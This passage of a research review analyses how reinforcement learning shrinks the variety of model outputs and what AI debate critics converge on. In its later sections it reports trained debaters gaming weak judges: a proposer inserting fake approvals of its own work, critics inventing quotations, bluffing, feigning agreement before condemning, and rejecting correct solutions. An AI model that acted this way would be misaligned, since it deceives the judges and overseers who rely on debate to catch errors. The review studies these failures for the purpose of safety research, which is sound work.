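*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to conclude the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, but that probability can be far too small to matter. At β = 0.001, the second critique in the example would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

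Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues instead argue that diversity falls because training implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between a model and a target distribution. Minimising it is known for concentrating a model on a few high-probability regions of the target and neglecting the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too inflexible to match the whole target. A flexible model trained to the optimum would match the target closely, so the target's shape would determine how much variety remained.

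The two accounts overlap when every correct answer earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0. Kruszewski and colleagues aim for the reference distribution with the incorrect answers removed, and the KL optimum approaches that same distribution as β shrinks. In that case, the two accounts differ on whether training reaches the target. Debate adds a difficulty, because sound critiques rarely all earn the same reward. A judge may accept one critique slightly more often than another because it is shorter or easier to check, and a small β turns that small preference into a large difference in probability.

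### How equally good arguments disappear

A false claim may have several refutations that work equally well. Without a penalty, the expected reward is the same however the critic divides its probability among them. Dropping some of them therefore doesn't increase the expected reward, but training can still lead the critic to do so.

Suppose two critiques always persuade the judge and a third never does, and their initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two winners have the same positive advantage, but the first gets a larger update because its probability is higher. By the time the losing critique's probability has fallen to 0.01, the winners are at 0.78 and 0.21. When it has fallen to 0.0001, they are at 0.965 and 0.035, although this second stage takes far longer because the winners' advantage shrinks with the loser's probability. If all the remaining critiques earned the same reward,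 every advantage would be zero and this drift would stop.

Sinha and colleagues blame the expected-reward objective for the drift, but the update rule matters too. Cui and colleagues also analyse the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for its effect on the policy's probabilities. In their simplified setting, it changes a logit by ηA, without the factor π. The logits of two critiques with the same advantage then change by the same amount, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant even though the objective is the same.

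Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a small grid with several equally rewarding regions. The two-dimensional version had four such regions, and a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration. They then divided each reward by an estimate of how often the policy produced that outcome, which cancels the factor π. The new policy covered all four regions, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The two-dimensional result is good evidence that the factor π can cause collapse among equally rewarded outcomes, though a grid is much simpler than a set of arguments.

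Chance can have a similar effect. Suppose a critic has only two critiques and each persuades the judge half the time. In a group of eight samples, one critique will often do better by luck, and the update will favour it. The next update is equally likely to favour either critique, so the difference between their logits wanders at random, with nothing to pull it back unless training includes a penalty.

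The drift also slows once the split is lopsided. If the critic makes one critique 99% of the time, most groups of eight contain only that critique and provide no evidence about the other. A run that drifts this far by chance can therefore stay there for a long time.

Some algorithms also introduce a bias that does not come from the rewards. GRPO often reuses a batch of samples for several updates and applies clipping, which excludes a sample from the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simple case in which rewards are random, so they contain no information about which outputs are better. In that case, the limit on probability increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Clipping could therefore change how evenly a critic uses two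 critiques even if the judge cannot tell them apart.

A KL penalty counters this drift. Equal rewards cancel in the ratio formula, so equally good arguments keep their reference ratio at the optimum. In the table, the second and third critiques stay at 3 to 2 for every β. If chance moves them away from that ratio, the penalty pushes them back, though only weakly when β is small. But as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, if two outputs have the same reward, the one that starts out less likely stays less likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

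### When the opponent also changes

The derivations so far treat each critique's win rate as fixed. In debate training, the win rate also depends on the proposer, which is learning at the same time.

The softmax update still holds at each step if A is the advantage against the current proposer. The covariance formula also holds for a given solution, because it depends only on the critic's current probabilities and the change in its logits. If one model plays both roles, training on the proposer's turns may also change the critic's logits, and the first version of the formula covers that too. However, as the proposer learns to write different solutions, the average entropy over a whole run can change even if the critic's response to each solution stays the same, because the critic may use a different range of arguments on the new solutions.

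The rich-get-richer loop is less certain to continue, because it depends on the same critique keeping its advantage. Suppose the first critique in the example has reached a probability of 0.73, and the proposer then learns to avoid the flaw it attacks. If the critique's win rate falls to 40% while the others stay at 50%, its advantage becomes negative. The update now lowers its logit and raises the other two, so entropy rises. This correction depends on the critic still sampling another critique that works.

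*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies the same formula to a game between two models, replacing the fixed reward with the expected payoff against the opponent. The KL optimum is then a best response to the current proposer. After the proposer's change, the optimal shares of the three critiques at β = 0.1 move from 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 to about 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. At β = 0.02, the first critique's optimal share drops from over 99% to under 1%. A small change in the proposer can thus require an almost complete change in the critic, which would have to shift to critiques it had nearly stopped making.

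If the proposer changes again and all three critiques win equally often, the optimum returns to the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because it depends only on the current win rates and the reference model. Training without a penalty doesn't pull the critic back to the reference probabilities, so its probabilities continue to reflect the opponents it met earlier.

Ties may also be more common in debate than in ordinary reward training. Sometimes a critic cannot tell which flaw a solution contains and must choose among several attacks. At an equilibrium without a penalty, the attacks it mixes must win equally often, because otherwise it could do better by dropping the weaker ones. The attacks that such a critic needs to keep using would therefore be tied. If the critic neglected one of them, a proposer that quickly exploited the gap would make that attack more rewarding again and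 could restore the balance, but a slower proposer would give the critic time to drift toward a few attacks.

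## How much variety reasoning training removes

The most detailed measurements of lost variety come from models trained on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each final answer, so the reward for a given answer never changes, and the model has no opponent. Token entropy usually falls early in training while average accuracy rises. It is harder to tell whether the model also loses ways of solving problems.

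### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models on mathematics and coding problems. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and, as base models, had previously been trained only to predict text. The runs had no KL penalty or other device to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 steps accounted for 94% and 93%.

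A simple formula fitted the results:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. Exp(H) is roughly the effective number of candidate tokens at each position, and in the formula accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one. If entropy starts at 0.6 nats, a model that reaches 0.1 has made 87% of the gain the formula allows. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

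Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The average error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for code. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

A model can become more accurate without a lasting fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dipped and then hovered around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook an ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model trades entropy for reward, but their fit only shows that reward rose as entropy fell in runs where nothing kept entropy from falling. They also say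 that their formula may not be universal, because other models and training data have produced different patterns.

Entropy can also fall without visible harm. In Jin and colleagues' runs, which used only mathematical training data, average accuracy on a coding benchmark rose as entropy fell (rank correlation −0.89). But higher entropy went with higher pass@64 on three of the five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.59. The correlations were weaker on the other two.

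### Problems the trained model no longer solves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. In all three, the trained model did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

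They also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training with GRPO. The training used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and they tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
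|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the test problems, accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, when pass@1 rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.4.

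The losses come from problems that the model sometimes solved before training but never solved afterwards. On one benchmark, Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of coding problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 afterwards, losing four and gaining one.

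The equivalent for a critic would be to refute most false solutions more often, but almost never refute a few that it used to catch occasionally.

### The dispute over many attempts

A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may get the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that each model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced sound reasoning at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model on 23 of its own. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on five of the six problems the researchers could judge clearly, and the trained model on four of six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that guessing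 does not explain the base model's advantage. The coding results also support this, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

A change in pass@k also does not necessarily mean that a model has gained or lost an ability. Suppose a base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 2.5%. If training happens to sample the solution and raises its probability to 10%, pass@256 becomes almost 100%, although the base model could already produce the solution. The solution to another problem might fall from 10% to one in 10,000, making that problem look unsolvable even though the model could still solve it. Average pass@256 reflects the net effect of these changes.

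Yue and colleagues argue that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, and that trained models use reasoning already present in the base model. As evidence, they show that the base model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens in the trained model's solutions. However, they tested this on only two problems, and a long solution can consist of likely tokens and still be extremely rare as a whole.

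The paper's own results show that training does not always reduce coverage. It compared six algorithms on the same model, with the GRPO run stopped at 150 steps. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six had a higher pass@256 than the base model's 69.1%, and the best reached 69.7%. On MATH500, all six beat the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. A few problems could account for these differences, but the results don't fit a general rule that training narrows what a model can solve.

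Other researchers report that training can raise pass@k. *ProRL* (2025) reports this with much longer training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take reasoning beyond the base model. Two findings from Yue and colleagues are compatible with such results. When they increased samples per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, although the trained model still scored below the base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could therefore learn to solve more problems than it could at the start.

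There is good evidence that ordinary RLVR reduces coverage when it continues for hundreds of steps on a fixed set of problems. The evidence that this is a limit of reinforcement learning in general is much weaker. In the GRPO run, the losses in coverage were modest compared with the gains in single-attempt accuracy.

### Convergence on one format

Success rates do not show which methods a model uses. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) came closer to counting methods by training small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The data included three sets of worked solutions to mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 present solutions as code in two recognisable styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary English, so the researchers could see which style each answer followed.

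A model with 150 million parameters was trained on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing almost all its solutions in the TinyGSM style. Accuracy rose most during this switch. Later, pass@64 declined slightly.

Training sometimes made an initially less common style dominant. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but TinyGSM became dominant during training. This can happen when a less common option earns a higher reward, as the softmax update predicts.

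When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training text, the new model began with a similar mix of styles, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. But this time training converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and the model ended up less accurate than the previous one. Training favored the more accurate style in most of their experiments, but this case shows that it can shift a model from a better method to a worse one even when the reward is always correct.

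A larger model, with one billion parameters, produced mostly English solutions after training on the same text as the first small model. The style that becomes dominant therefore depends on the model as well as on its training text.

A format is broader than an argument family. Two programs in the TinyGSM style may solve a problem in different ways, and a program and an English explanation may use the same idea. Still, training in the experiment converged on one kind of solution, not just one wording. If a debater converged in the same way, the judge's preference for one kind of critique could quickly eliminate the others during training.

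### Variety lost on unsolved problems

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B to examine whether training reduces variety only on problems the model has learned to solve, or on unsolved problems too. A loss limited to solved problems would do little harm, because the model already has an answer that works. For each training problem, the researchers counted the different final answers the model had produced so far, then drew the same number of samples from the untrained model and counted its different answers.

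*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that a model gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems during training than before it. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, that problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update, so the loss of variety must come from training on other problems. Training solved problems faster at first than repeated sampling from the untrained model, but eventually solved fewer.

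The natural explanation is that the model uses the same weights for all problems, so when it becomes more decisive on problems it can solve, it also becomes more decisive on the rest. Part of the difference could also arise because the two models leave somewhat different problems unsolved, and some problems lead to a wider range of wrong answers than others. The count also misses changes of method that produce the same answer.

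If the mathematical result carries over, the critic's success against other solutions could make it even less likely to try the misused-theorem attack on the false solution that gives 50 in the divisibility example. This could happen even though four critiques of that solution that all fail to persuade the judge produce no update. The critic would then try a narrower range of attacks on the solution where it most needs a new one.

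### Methods that keep entropy up

Several methods try to slow or reverse the fall in entropy by changing how much some tokens influence training. One of the simplest alters the clipping limits in GRPO, which apply to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it:

ρ = π_new / π_old

A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, is above 1 + ε_high. A token with a negative advantage stops once ρ is below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are usually 0.2. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have to reach 108%.

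The DAPO training recipe raises ε_high from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2. If a rare token's probability grew exactly to the limit in each of ten batches, it would increase about sixfold under the usual limit and twelvefold under DAPO's. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change prevented entropy collapse and raised entropy. Raising ε_low to 0.28 had the opposite effect, because training could then reduce the probabilities of rare tokens further. Lowering ε_low to 0.12 slowed the collapse, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* also recommends tightening this limit to keep entropy up.

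Cui and colleagues instead look for the tokens that appear to do most to reduce entropy. For each token in a batch they compute

Cov(yᵢ) = (log π(yᵢ) − average log π) × (A(yᵢ) − average A)

The score is high when a token has both an unusually high probability and an unusually high advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. The Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-scoring tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. Each method affects no more than about two tokens in a thousand.

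Cui and colleagues compared these methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with ε_high at 0.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where it flattened out under ordinary GRPO. The larger model benefited more from both covariance methods. Asymmetric clipping also raised entropy and at first improved accuracy, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

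The covariance score may work for a somewhat different reason than the one Cui and colleagues give. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* compared predicted and actual changes in entropy on three models and found that the covariance estimate had almost no correlation with the actual changes (0.05 or less). Its own estimate, which also accounts for the entropy at each position, had correlations of about 0.4. Cui and colleagues had reported that the predicted and actual curves were similar over a whole run, which is an easier test than predicting individual changes.

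*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* uses a method called STEER, which gives less weight to tokens estimated to cause a large change in entropy. The paper reports higher accuracy for STEER than for competing methods on six mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

A more direct method is to add an entropy bonus, αH, to the training objective, where α controls the strength of the bonus. Cui and colleagues found α hard to tune. Values of 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy rise sharply. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. Jin and colleagues had better results with an adaptive version, which adjusts α during training and turns the bonus off when entropy is high enough.

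A bonus can also go to individual tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and in passages where a model checks its own work, so it adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found in tests that once entropy had started to decline, this method made it fall faster than ordinary GRPO did. Tokens chosen at uncertain positions tend to cause the largest changes in entropy, so giving them more weight can speed up a fall as well as a rise.

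Tokens with positive advantages drive most of the fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues propose another approach, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which keeps these tokens but reduces their weight, adjusting it during training. They report that it controls entropy while accuracy remains competitive.

### Whether higher entropy preserves solutions

Most of these comparisons report entropy and accuracy, which don't show whether a method kept any solutions that training would otherwise have removed. Jin and colleagues find that models with higher entropy give more diverse responses, but other experiments show that entropy can rise without restoring the lost solutions.

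Yue and colleagues tested this by raising a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. On one benchmark, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model solved slightly more problems at the higher temperature but still fewer than the base model, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

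Raising the temperature has a limited effect on variety because it changes all probabilities by the same rule. Suppose a trained model has two methods, and at temperature 1 it uses the second once in 10,000 attempts. If one early choice determines the method, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the second method more than 100 times as likely, but it would still have less than a 1% chance of appearing even once in 256 attempts. The higher temperature also makes every other choice more random, including wording.

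The results for DAPO are similar. *EchoRL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each algorithm. DAPO averaged 47.7% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 44.6%, a difference well outside the reported margins of error. But in Yue and colleagues' comparison on the Omni-MATH test problems, DAPO had the lowest pass@256 of the six algorithms, at 67.0%. DAPO also changes how training selects problems, so the result cannot be attributed to clipping alone. It does show that a recipe designed to keep entropy up can improve average accuracy and still lose coverage.

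Rewards for different answers address variety more directly. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* tested one bonus for answers that the model had rarely given to a problem during training, and a separate penalty for repeating an answer within a group. With n samples, the penalty for answer aᵢ is

bᵢ = −(1/n) × (number of other samples with the same answer)

If five of eight samples give the same answer, each of those five receives a penalty of 4/8, while an answer that appears only once receives none. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over two runs.

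| | GRPO | Bonus for rare answers | Penalty for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, correct solutions | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Token entropy, incorrect solutions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.153 |
| Distinct answers in 8 samples, solved problems | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Distinct answers in 8 samples, unsolved problems | 4.81 | 4.86 | 5.39 |

The penalty increased variety almost entirely on problems the model had not yet solved, where trying more answers can help it find the right one. Both methods generally improved test results over GRPO, and the penalty did better at large k by the end of training. The bonus for rare answers barely changed the number of different answers in a single group, but it led the model to try more answers over the whole run. A critic could likewise keep discovering useful attacks during training without using many of them at any one time.

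These methods depend on telling answers apart, which is easy when each answer is a number. A version for critics would have to group critiques by the flaw each one points out.

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest example of a KL penalty preserving a type of solution. When they increased the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, their small model still preferred TinyGSM code but kept writing some solutions in English. Its accuracy on one attempt was similar, and its pass@64 remained stable. But when Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on one attempt was similar and pass@128 was much lower. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

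Entropy is thus a useful warning sign, and researchers can control it, but keeping it high does not guarantee that a particular solution survives. Zhao and colleagues tracked the English solutions by name, so they could see that those solutions survived. A test of a debate critic would need to track individual attacks in the same way.

### From an answer key to a judge

A mathematics checker gives every correct answer the same reward, however the model reached it, so Yue and colleagues had to inspect the reasoning by hand. They found a few problems that a model had solved only through faulty reasoning. Training on mathematics still narrows a model towards methods that produce right answers. In debate, the reward depends on the argument itself, so a critic could narrow towards objections that sound convincing to a particular judge, including false ones.

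With the checker, training on a problem also stops pushing the model towards any one method once all the sampled answers are correct. A judge may still rate one sound critique above another, so training can continue to reduce the variety of the critic's arguments after it has learned to win.

A mathematics model can use the same method for a problem indefinitely because the answer key never changes, but a critic's method may stop working because the proposer is also learning.

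## What trained debaters have converged on

Critics trained by reinforcement learning have come to rely on a few attacks, some sound and some dishonest. Researchers learned this mostly by reading transcripts. They did not count the arguments that critics stopped making after training in any of the experiments described here, so there is much better evidence for which arguments critics settle on than for which ones they lose.

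Early work used a different game, which assigned each debater an answer to defend. A team at Anthropic in 2023, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael in 2024, trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that both teams made a debater defend the wrong answer half the time. Such a debater learns to argue for whichever side it is given, so this work cannot show which errors a proposer comes to favour when it chooses its own answer, or whether its critic still attacks those errors.

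### Debate with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to set the debaters' rewards.

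They compared debate with a simpler method, in which the judge reads a solution without any critique, and with RLVR, where the answer key does set the reward.

| Training method | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent evidence.

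The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge voted for the proposer more and more often while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth.

The solution-only runs also give the clearest measure of convergence on a single trick. The proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, approving its own work. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one published example, the proposer counts the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. It assumes that the last letter to arrive is always the first one typed after lunch, gets 128, and adds that the critic "can't find flaws". The judge accepted this solution, which skips the cases where the last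 letter was typed before lunch or arrived later in the afternoon. Including those cases gives 704. A real critic checking for skipped cases might have caught the error.

In preliminary runs, the added critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without a restriction like this.

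The hundred-word limit also restricts how much variety a critic can use. It leaves room for little more than one objection, and the critic's instructions called for exactly one. If the critic picks the wrong objection, a false solution can be accepted even when the critic would have raised the right one on another attempt.

### The critic's late habits

Late in training, the critic had two main strategies. It pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims in the solution, which convinced the judge. Otherwise it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

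The critic also rarely conceded that a solution was correct by the end of training, though it had often done so early on. The reward is enough to explain this, even if exploration did not fail. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of a correct solution. Seven of them, including some concessions, win no votes, and one quibble wins a single vote. The quibble's reward is 0.125 and the group average is 0.016, so the quibble has an advantage of +0.109 and the other critiques have negative advantages. Such cases are common because, at 75% accuracy, about three-quarters of the solutions the critic sees contain no wrong answer to expose. Much of its training therefore rewards any critique that takes a vote or two from a correct solution.

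Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The other told it to give the strongest case against the solution and never to suggest it was right. Training produced the same combative, nitpicking behaviour with both prompts.

This is good evidence that the reward can override an instruction to be honest, but weaker evidence of convergence from different starting points. Only one of the four debate runs in the main comparison used a different prompt, and all four began with the same weights and faced the same judge. The two prompts also shared a central instruction to find the "single, outcome-changing error". That exact phrase appears in two published critiques from 60% and 65% of the way through training. A phrase that recurs in a trained critic's output may therefore come from its prompt, and someone counting repeated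 wording would mistake it for an effect of training.

One of those two critiques concerns a problem that asks for the smallest product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer works out a lower limit for one sum, assumes that the sum can reach it, and gets a minimum of about 15.86. The critic replies that the three underlying numbers could not all be real at this limit. The critic is right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checks the algebra and rejects the solution.

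The other critique is of a correct solution to a problem about geometric sequences. The critic claims that the proposer mishandled the case where the first term is zero, although the proposer had checked that case separately. The judge works through the objection and dismisses it.

Both critiques accuse the proposer of mishandling a special case or a limit, but only one is right. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how often the critic was right. They do show that the heading "skipped steps or unjustified claims" covers both a sound refutation specific to one solution and an accusation that a critic could adapt to almost any solution.

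### Comparing checkpoints

The win rate can stay steady while both players improve, so Kenton and colleagues tested saved versions of the proposer and critic from slightly different points in training against each other. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. Beyond those points, they found no consistent progress on either side and no clear cycling, where players return to strategies they had abandoned.

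The opponents in these matches were only 5% of the run apart, so the test is insensitive to slow forgetting. Suppose the critic's chance of catching a misused theorem fell steadily from 24% to zero over 60% of training, or two percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints. If one solution in ten contained such an error, the overall win rate would change by only 0.2 points between those checkpoints, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Matches between a late critic and a much earlier proposer would be a better test, especially if the results were separated by type of error.

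### How a weaker judge changed the critic

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid critiques almost always pointed out transcription mistakes.

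The starting model and the game were the same as before, so the change in the judge is the likely cause. A judge with little room to reason can confirm a transcription mistake by comparing two lines, but it would struggle to confirm that a theorem does not apply. Sound objections that are hard to confirm would then win few votes, and training would do little to reinforce them. The variety of a critic's sound arguments may depend on what its judge can check.

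When the proposer could reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. But the critic's opening attack stayed much the same, and Kenton and colleagues say it was not what they had hoped for. Good proposer accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the critic has kept a useful range of arguments.

### A critic that condemned every solution

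Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which judge hacking got worse during training. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. In the shorter version of the game, the critic spoke once after the proposer. In the longer version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic spoke last.

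After about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, repeatedly calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. It also learned to agree in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, rejections of correct solutions also rose, but more slowly.

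The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. This is possible because training compares solutions with each other. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If half the solutions in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.125, so a correct solution has an average advantage of +0.075 and an incorrect one −0.075, and the proposer still learns to be correct. But if 90% of its solutions are correct, the judge gives the right verdict only 27.5% of the time.

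Of the behaviours described here, this is the closest to a collapse onto one argument. A critic can say "This is not a complete proof" about any solution, so always saying it is the same habit as always claiming a skipped case. But the results come from a single random seed, and the description comes from reading transcripts. The task may also have encouraged the habit, because a critic that rarely sees a wrong answer has little to gain from learning to tell one flaw from another. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

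The same experimenters also tried games in which each debater proposed its own solution. The two often gave essentially the same one, and then agreed or argued about superficial details. This overlap would matter for safety, because a debater has no reason to expose an error that is also in its own answer. But it isn't clear evidence that training reduces variety, because two copies of a model may well give the same answer before any debate training, and the experimenters don't report a comparison of answers before and after.

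### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou (2026) report in the abstract of *When Debate Fails* that debaters converged on degenerate strategies or collapsed into uninformative equilibria, which at first looks like more evidence of collapse. The debaters played prover–estimator debate, a newer version of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover chooses the one whose probability it rates as most mistaken. The process repeats until an outside model can check the remaining claim.

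Most experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on questions about passages several thousand words long. The run lasted up to 100 iterations, and the prover was scheduled for an update every five, which allows at most about 20 updates. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

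A policy that hardly changed during training cannot have converged on a new strategy. The debates also seem to be poor because the model could not do the task. In a published transcript from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims have little to do with the original one, and the estimator gives probabilities close to 50%. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, also showed no clear sign of learning.

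Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, not merely from scale. But they also list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. The experiment supports the claim that this game is hard to learn more strongly than the claim that learning it leads to collapse.

A model can lose a rare argument with almost no change in its KL divergence from the original model. If it stops making an argument that it used with probability p and scales up the probabilities of everything else proportionally, its divergence from the original is −ln(1 − p). For an argument that it used 1% of the time, that is about 0.01 nats.

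### Missing measurements of variety

None of these three experiments reports a measure of argument diversity or the entropy of the critic's output. Kenton and colleagues report rewards, the proposer's accuracy, the judge's agreement with the answer key and the matches between checkpoints. They describe the critic's strategies but not how often it used each one. The Qwen experimenters report accuracy and the judge's errors. Guan and Hou report rewards, calibration and KL divergence. Their abstract also mentions an analysis with PCA and t-SNE, two methods for plotting high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, but the paper contains no such plots.

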